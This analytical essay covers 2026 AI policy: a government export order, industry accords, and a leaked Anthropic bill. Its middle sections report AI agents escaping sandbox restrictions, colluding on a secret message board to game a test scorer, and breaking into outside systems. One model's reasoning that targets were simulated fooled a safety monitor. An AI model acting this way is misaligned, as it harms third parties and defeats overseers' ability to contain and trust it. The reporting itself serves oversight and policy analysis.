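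But the complaint came from Amazon, which had reason to want Anthropic to succeed, and the government soon put pressure on OpenAI too. Before GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release to customers whom officials had approved. Anthropic instead received an order that took away a product people were already using. Its resistance to earlier requests may explain the difference. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If officials made those requests before 12 June, the order looks more like the next step after a refusal than revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hostility may well have made officials quicker to act and slower to explain themselves, but their treatment of OpenAI suggests that they would have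 worried about Fable 5 anyway.

### Licensing without rules

Whatever the motive, the government was now deciding which models companies could sell and to whom. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The licensing system Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 included an agency, a set of tests and independent audits. The June 2026 approval process had no published test that a model had to pass, no deadline for a decision and no clear route of appeal.

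The companies disliked this improvised control more than the regulation many in their industry had opposed. Executives at frontier developers told Politico it was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a post quoted by the software company Paubox.

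The executives' comparison flatters Biden's proposals, since these had never taken a model off the market. It is also a little convenient, because parts of the industry had helped elect a president who promised to leave AI alone. But the executives were right about the uncertainty. A business that builds its software on Fable 5 can plan around a strict rule it knows in advance, but not around an unexpected letter that arrives on a Friday evening. The uncertainty also mattered to Anthropic because it had filed to sell shares to the public, and investors would have to consider that the government might switch off its best product again.

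Congress might take years to write a statute, and a fixed test could be out of date before it came into force. The Commerce Department, by contrast, acted within days of the launch. An emergency power would keep most of that speed even if it had a short time limit, required written reasons and was subject to quick court review. Anthropic's call for "a durable, transparent process" is compatible with such a power.

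The order may also change what officials learn from future warnings. In the earlier example, a warning that carried little risk for the company raised an official's estimate of the danger only from 10% to 14%. Suppose companies now fear that a warning will bring an export order, so the chance of their giving one falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the danger is real and from 0.6 to 0.2 when it isn't. A warning would then raise the estimate to 25%, because fewer companies would give false warnings. But they would also stay silent about 40% of real dangers instead of 10%. Governments that want to hear about dangers early therefore have a reason to be predictable in how they treat companies that report them.

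### "Back on the right side"

By September the relationship had improved. Lutnick opened a discussion with Brown at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, and Brown praised a post by Trump about data centers. The day before, a reporter had asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he answered, as Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick*. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

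Anthropic had fixed the fault that Amazon found and promised the government more access, so Lutnick had some grounds for trusting it more than in June. But the reason he gave was that the company had followed instructions. He cited neither a new test of its models nor a new rule for judging them. The Pentagon was still defending its finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

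## July to September 2026: incidents, pauses and calls to slow down

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back on the market, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself using software tools. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

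The agents had been taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents looked for help on other companies' computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

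Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI later found that its scorer lacked the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

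On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the break-ins by searching 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. One model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. According to Axios, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

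| | OpenAI | Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in at an outside organization | 9 July | April | January |
| Company identified it | 20 July | 24 July | August or September |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July | September |
| What led to the discovery | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face's announcement | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Gathering records for METR |

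Both companies told the public within a week of understanding what had happened, but they were slow to notice it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the board, and the staff on call let the test continue. In a letter to Amodei of 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's admission.

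### Were the warnings right?

Developers had warned for years that models might break into computer systems or escape human control. In 2023 Altman proposed requiring models to pass a test of whether they could escape onto the internet. The July break-in supports these warnings better than any system card because the victim, Hugging Face, reported it first. Hugging Face had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models and did not know they were responsible. UK AISI, which is also independent of the companies, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

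The incidents support only some of the warnings. They did not involve biological weapons, the subject of Amodei's 2023 forecast, and they don't show that any model wanted power for itself. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise. OpenAI's agents strayed further. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group, though the group was still trying to pass a test, and others refused to take part. The companies had also told the models to hack something and had left out the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

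Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Real incidents may therefore have been rare mainly because models rarely had both an open connection and an impossible task, rather than because the models showed restraint. Anthropic is unsure how far its simulations predict behavior in the real world.

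### Negligence or a harder problem

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, left open whether the hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Ordinary security rules and lawsuits can deal with negligence, but governments have a reason to limit what companies build if those companies cannot control their models even when they are careful.

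The companies involved were negligent. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring software for these tests. It estimated that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and its testing partner failed to check that the internet connection was closed.

But careless security doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers once they had the chance. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds to complete a task. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because Claude kept writing that everything it saw was a simulation. In September Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets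 were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitors also failed to flag the attack, because Claude's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents.

### What the failures mean for trust

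A company that runs a test carelessly may still be right about the danger, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly erred by showing too little alarm. OpenAI's staff thought the June alert did not justify stopping the test. Anthropic first blamed its testing arrangements and later had to blame the model as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August.

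This is some evidence against the charge of fear-mongering, but it doesn't refute it. Underestimating a danger can cause an accident that then gets investigated, and exaggerating one doesn't. Anthropic could also have understated the danger in its own tests and overstated it to Congress.

The failures give officials good reason to distrust assurances of safety. The Next Web's headline refers to filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic failed to run them on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic also told Casar that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the three break-ins. He replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld its logs.

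The METR review only partly solved this problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its agreement with the company limited the study to the agents' behavior around the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all the data came from one week. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. The Decoder reported that, for a thorough inquiry, METR would want to run the models itself, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Anthropic's later agreement with METR comes closer to such an inquiry. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

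### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until a new version dropped it on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* replaces the promise with public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company doesn't have to stop any work if it misses a goal, though missing one may embarrass it.

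Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead. This argument is coherent, and is also the best one for rules that bind everyone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. The new condition may also rarely apply, because Anthropic and OpenAI are close at the frontier.

Anyone can verify the change by comparing the two versions of the policy. It hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but freed the company from a promise that might have done it far more harm. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will revise a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome, and officials should remember this when they consider voluntary agreements. It does little to show that Anthropic stopped believing in the danger, since a worried company might reason the same way.

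### What the pauses cost

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI wrote that this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, and METR's review did not cover that claim. The delay was fairly short, as OpenAI started the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

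Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models, along with some of its riskier training. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training. It had made a larger sacrifice in April, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. Over 10% of those tasks turned out to have problems. To improve security, it also moved about 150 product engineers to other work and stopped developing most new features. These decisions are better evidence of concern than the summer pauses, because Anthropic made them before any public scandal. But a company would want to protect valuable models from theft anyway, and Anthropic is the only source for this account.

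Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been OpenAI's most expensive decision. On 20 September an agent in one of the company's training runs again got past restrictions on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

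The company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue a better model would have earned. Outsiders could see that the new model was not on sale but could not check why.

All the pauses after July also have a commercial explanation. With investigators asking questions, even a company that cared only about profit would hesitate to release a model that might break into other people's computers. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what the companies believed, even if pausing made the models safer.

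Amodei claimed in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

### The employees' letter

In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for preparations to slow AI development if that became necessary. A copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 867 of them named. Thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the news from OpenAI then alarmed many people further and changed the debate about when to slow down.

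The signatories know more than most people about how these companies work, and many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But the letter asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, so signing it required little sacrifice. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed, which made it safe for their staff to sign.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that equity is strong evidence that he was sincere.

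### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to manage it, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how misaligned agents might behave. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported his warning that within 6 to 12 months more powerful agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike many earlier warnings, this one includes a timeframe and a sum, but because he said only that this "could" happen, he would not clearly be wrong if it didn't.

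He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's, while keeping controls on chip exports.

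Amodei argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because existing models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety research. This is a plausible argument for slowing down, but it weakens the one he made to the Senate in 2023, that safety research required building more powerful models. If he replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to study and those of 2026 are not, Anthropic would have less reason to build the next one quickly.

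Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he also said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because companies use AI to build better AI before they release anything. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns.

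Some readers suspected a marketing ploy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a tension between the essay and Anthropic's planned share sale. An agreed slowdown could also suit Anthropic and OpenAI by preserving their lead over smaller rivals. But investors pay for growth, and a chief executive who promises less of it risks a lower share price.

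The first step is the essay's main evidence of what Amodei believes, because Anthropic promised to take it alone and had begun by November. Evaluators inside the company can embarrass it and check future claims about pauses. The other two steps require nothing of Anthropic unless competitors and governments agree, so a company that expected them to refuse could propose a slowdown at little risk.

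### How officials responded

President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which repeats Sacks's serious objection that caution could let China win the race. Axios reported that Trump also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which doesn't address Amodei's evidence. Amodei shares the concern about China and insists that a slowdown must not let it take the lead. China's Global Times nevertheless called his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

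Trump and Amodei therefore disagree partly about how much time the United States can spare. Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead. If he is right, Trump's objection is much weaker. If the lead is only a few months, the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would use it up, unless export controls slowed China by a similar amount.

On 10 August Casar asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and he complained that its reply did not fully answer. The fourth incident justified his question, but as a single member of the House minority he could not force the company to hand over its logs. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents.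 On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

Eight states have gone further and sued OpenAI. According to thezvi, they want a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that the models "will be aligned with human values".

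Such an order might have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test. But if it covered all testing, it would also stop the tests that reveal what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. There is no agreed way to show that a model is aligned with human values, so the second demand could become a permanent ban for OpenAI while its competitors carried on. The states may gain more from the lawsuit itself, because a court can compel OpenAI to hand over internal documents and its staff to testify under oath about the signs they missed in May and June.

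## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the idea of an industry regulator

Two days before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the AI industry pay for a body to test its most powerful models. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, bases the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

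FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches trading for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its power comes from federal law, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, and Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators in this way.

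In the AI version, a standards body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above them would count as frontier. Developers would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

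The voluntary stage would need no new law, but the mandatory stage probably would, because the SEC's authority covers securities and AI models aren't securities.

### The case for it, and FINRA's record

The proposal appealed to companies that had just experienced the June export order, because it offered known tests and a 30-day limit. Industry money could also pay for experts and computing that a government agency would struggle to afford. The government's own testing body, CAISI, was in trouble that month. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

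Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draw up a White House version in which the regulator would report to the SEC, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Amodei wanted something stronger, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a release from its first day.

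FINRA is an awkward model, however. Kahn lists complaints that it goes easy on the firms that fund it, including one from Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said its fines were too low. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labeled none, though a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that the writing of safety standards be funded only from outside the industry, while AI companies help pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies.

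### Sacks's objection

In July David Sacks thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. By August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Freedom Bunker quotes him arguing that the "self" in self-regulation was "a total fig leaf". The body would report to the government and approve models before release, so he saw it as the drug-style regulator that Amodei had always wanted, under another name. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and China would win.

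Sacks was right that the mandatory stage would amount to licensing. His comparison with drugs and aircraft, which he said take years to approve, is weaker, because Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days. But a developer whose model fails has to fix it and presumably resubmit it, and the proposal doesn't limit how long that may take. The 30-day limit would be a better answer to Sacks if models could go on sale automatically when the testers missed it, though a staff shortage could then let a dangerous model through.

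### The objections of Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk

In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each urged Trump not to create the body, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Celebitchy's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency*. They reportedly feared it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trump took the plan no further. The White House was divided. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted more oversight, while Sacks wanted as little as possible, according to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the same report.

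The fear of entrenchment had some basis. Hassabis wanted the body to consult the leading developers on its first tests, so Meta and Musk's xAI might have had to pass tests that their strongest rivals had helped write. A board with an independent majority, or tests written without industry money, would deal with much of that problem. The three men also had their own interests, since Meta and xAI were trying to catch up and Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers.

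Zuckerberg also objected to delay. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that he told Trump in a private call that "even a month" could risk the US lead over China. Meta itself held back its Muse model for several months. One company's delay does less harm to that lead than a delay for everyone, but a 30-day review wouldn't stop the whole industry for a month either, since developers could keep training new models while testers examined a finished one.

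His main argument was that companies have a "strong natural incentive" to make AI safe, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. 24 Канал's *Уся галузь ШІ виступає за регулювання й сповільнення* reports that Huang made a similar case at a technology conference, saying that safety is a problem for engineers rather than lawyers. They are probably right about faults that customers notice. The July break-in was a different kind of failure, because the agents were running a test that no customer had ordered and the victim was another company, Hugging Face, which couldn't protect itself by choosing a different supplier.

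### What the companies signed

On 29 September, less than two weeks after the Journal reported that the regulator was dead, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of its text. Each company commits to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or get into systems in unintended ways.
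- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name an auditor for the whole industry or a testing method.

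Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon sent executives to the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of July 2023. Stan also relays reports that Zuckerberg had pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text.

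| | 2023 commitments | Hassabis's proposal | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | The company and outside testers | A standards body, working with federal agencies | The company, an auditor it hires and its board |
| When | Before release | Up to 30 days before release | During training and deployment |
| Power to block a release | None | Yes, in the mandatory stage | None |
| Penalty for a breach | None | No access to the US market, in the mandatory stage | None |

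Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord covers training. This is an improvement because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, long before any release. The accord also adds board oversight, which could help prevent failures like the one in May and June, when warnings reached OpenAI's staff but the test continued.

The accord doesn't require anyone to respond if a signatory breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* confirms that it isn't legally enforceable. The administration could still punish a company informally, through contracts or another export order, but it could have done that without an accord. State law may make the accord's controls easier to enforce, because a large developer that copies them into its SB 53 framework then has to follow them.

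### The argument with Amodei

Before the executives stood together around Trump for the cameras, several of them, including Huang, challenged Amodei over his public warnings, the Wall Street Journal reported. The fullest retelling is 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), whose account of the exchange comes entirely from unnamed people familiar with the meeting. After a lunch with about two dozen chief executives, a smaller group met White House aides in the Roosevelt Room to settle the accord's principles. There, the executives asked Amodei why he described the models' capabilities and risks in such extreme terms. Some of the sources said he answered that it was important to be honest with the public about the models and not to play down the risks.

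Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on the record that it was one of the most constructive and collegial industry meetings he had ever seen, according to Dagens PS's *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar*. He had reason to describe it that way, as he was in line to become Trump's next AI czar. But both accounts may be true, because people can press a colleague hard without being rude.

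As reported, the executives objected to Amodei's tone and did not identify any false claim by him. Yet Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, writes that Huang himself led the push to rename AI "super intelligence", a term that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

Amodei was at least giving investors much the same warning as he gave the public. In the leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which makes the warning a little more credible. The effect is small because investors mostly sue over risks that a company left out, so lawyers include every risk they can think of.

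### The task force and its deadlines

Gizmodo reported that Trump named Clayton on 4 October to head a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton had chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knew FINRA well, but his task was to carry out an agreement that did not provide for a regulator.

The task force met the six signatories on 3 December. The White House statement, as reported by CNA, gave the accord its first dates:

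| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

With dates set, a company can miss a deadline, which was impossible under the September text. But the auditors may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees are to review compliance by the day those standards are due. The committees' first reviews may therefore cover little more than whether the company has hired people and written documents. The phrase "aim to" also allows for a board not meeting in time.

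### What an outsider could check

By early January a journalist should be able to find out whether each company has named an auditor and announced a process. It will be much harder to find out whether the controls work. Under the accord the auditor reports to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to publish the findings or send them to the government. The company also chooses the auditor, so it could pick a lenient one. Someone comparing OpenAI with Meta would have no common test to use.

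The government has not made up for this with its own testing. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House had shown leading developers its framework for evaluating models but would not publish it, and that critics thought this gave those developers a head start. SB 53 requires disclosures about outside evaluators, which will reveal a little more.

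Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence that a company takes the danger seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more demanding promise, to admit embedded evaluators, and the other signatories promised little that an outsider could hold them to.

### Forestalling law or preparing it

In *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, a City Journal essay that favors self-regulation, the law professor Aram Gavoor writes that companies often regulate themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". Self-regulation can still serve the public if the companies' rules work. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws the opposite lesson from finance, arguing that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA is evidence for his view, since brokers obey it largely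 because the law makes them join and the SEC backs it.

The 2023 commitments led to law for a while. When eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed on that September, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action", and in October Biden issued a binding order on reporting. The 2026 accord is vaguer: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It sets no date for doing so and specifies no event that would start the process. Yoshua Bengio criticized Hassabis's proposal in July for lacking a clear roadmap from voluntary to mandatory rules, and his criticism applies more strongly to the accord.

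Some of the accord's supporters also seem to have wanted it in place of a law. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the regulator before they championed the accord. When Amodei raised safety concerns at the lunch, Zuckerberg reportedly answered that the best way to deal with them was for the industry to carry out the accord's principles. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord "a start" and Zuckerberg used almost the same words, but Zuckerberg had industry standards in mind as the next step and Amodei had legislation.

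Whether the accord helps bring about a law will depend largely on what the companies publish in 2027. If they release their minimum standards and their auditors' findings, Congress will have a draft to work from and some evidence of what compliance costs. If they keep both private, opponents of a law can cite the accord as proof that the problem is under control, and nobody outside the companies will be able to show otherwise. Anthropic can publish its own auditor's report without the other signatories' consent.

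## October to December 2026: a leaked bill and new proposals for law

On 16 October 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei signed the White House accord, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had published in June. Outsiders could now compare the company's private requests with its public ones.

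### What the framework asked for

Under the June framework, developers would publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models, and publish a review identifying any disagreements with the company. Anthropic warned that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

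The framework offered lawmakers several grounds for letting an agency stop a developer from deploying further models. The agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The block would last until the developer fixed the problem. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court, perhaps allowing emergency measures that would lapse if a judge did not uphold them.

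The framework would let a federal law override state law only if it was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and only for specific functions, such as testing and evaluator licensing.

The draft bill's critics also compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. That bill requires evaluators to hold a license, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

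### Overriding state law

The draft would override state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting, displacing most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws. But Anthropic's draft went further. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

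Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed Anthropic's own test. It was weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than existing state law, so by the framework's standard it should not have overridden any state law. Bores had little reason to be unfair to Anthropic, because a group the company funded had spent millions supporting his campaign for Congress.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and compared it to federal law on nuclear safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Cimino admitted the wording was "not precise enough". In the reply, which thezvi quotes at length, he promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate "a lab's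 capacity to shut down a model". He also pointed out that the draft preserved state common law on liability.

These concessions are smaller than they sound. A state could presumably require a company to be able to shut down a model, but that is different from ordering a shutdown. Liability lets a state court award damages after a disaster, whereas the critics wanted courts to be able to prevent one. The clause is also consistent with Anthropic's position in 2024, when it objected to SB 1047 mainly because the bill would have let California go to court before any harm occurred.

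### Going to court to block a model

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe before it could be shut down. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that no other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

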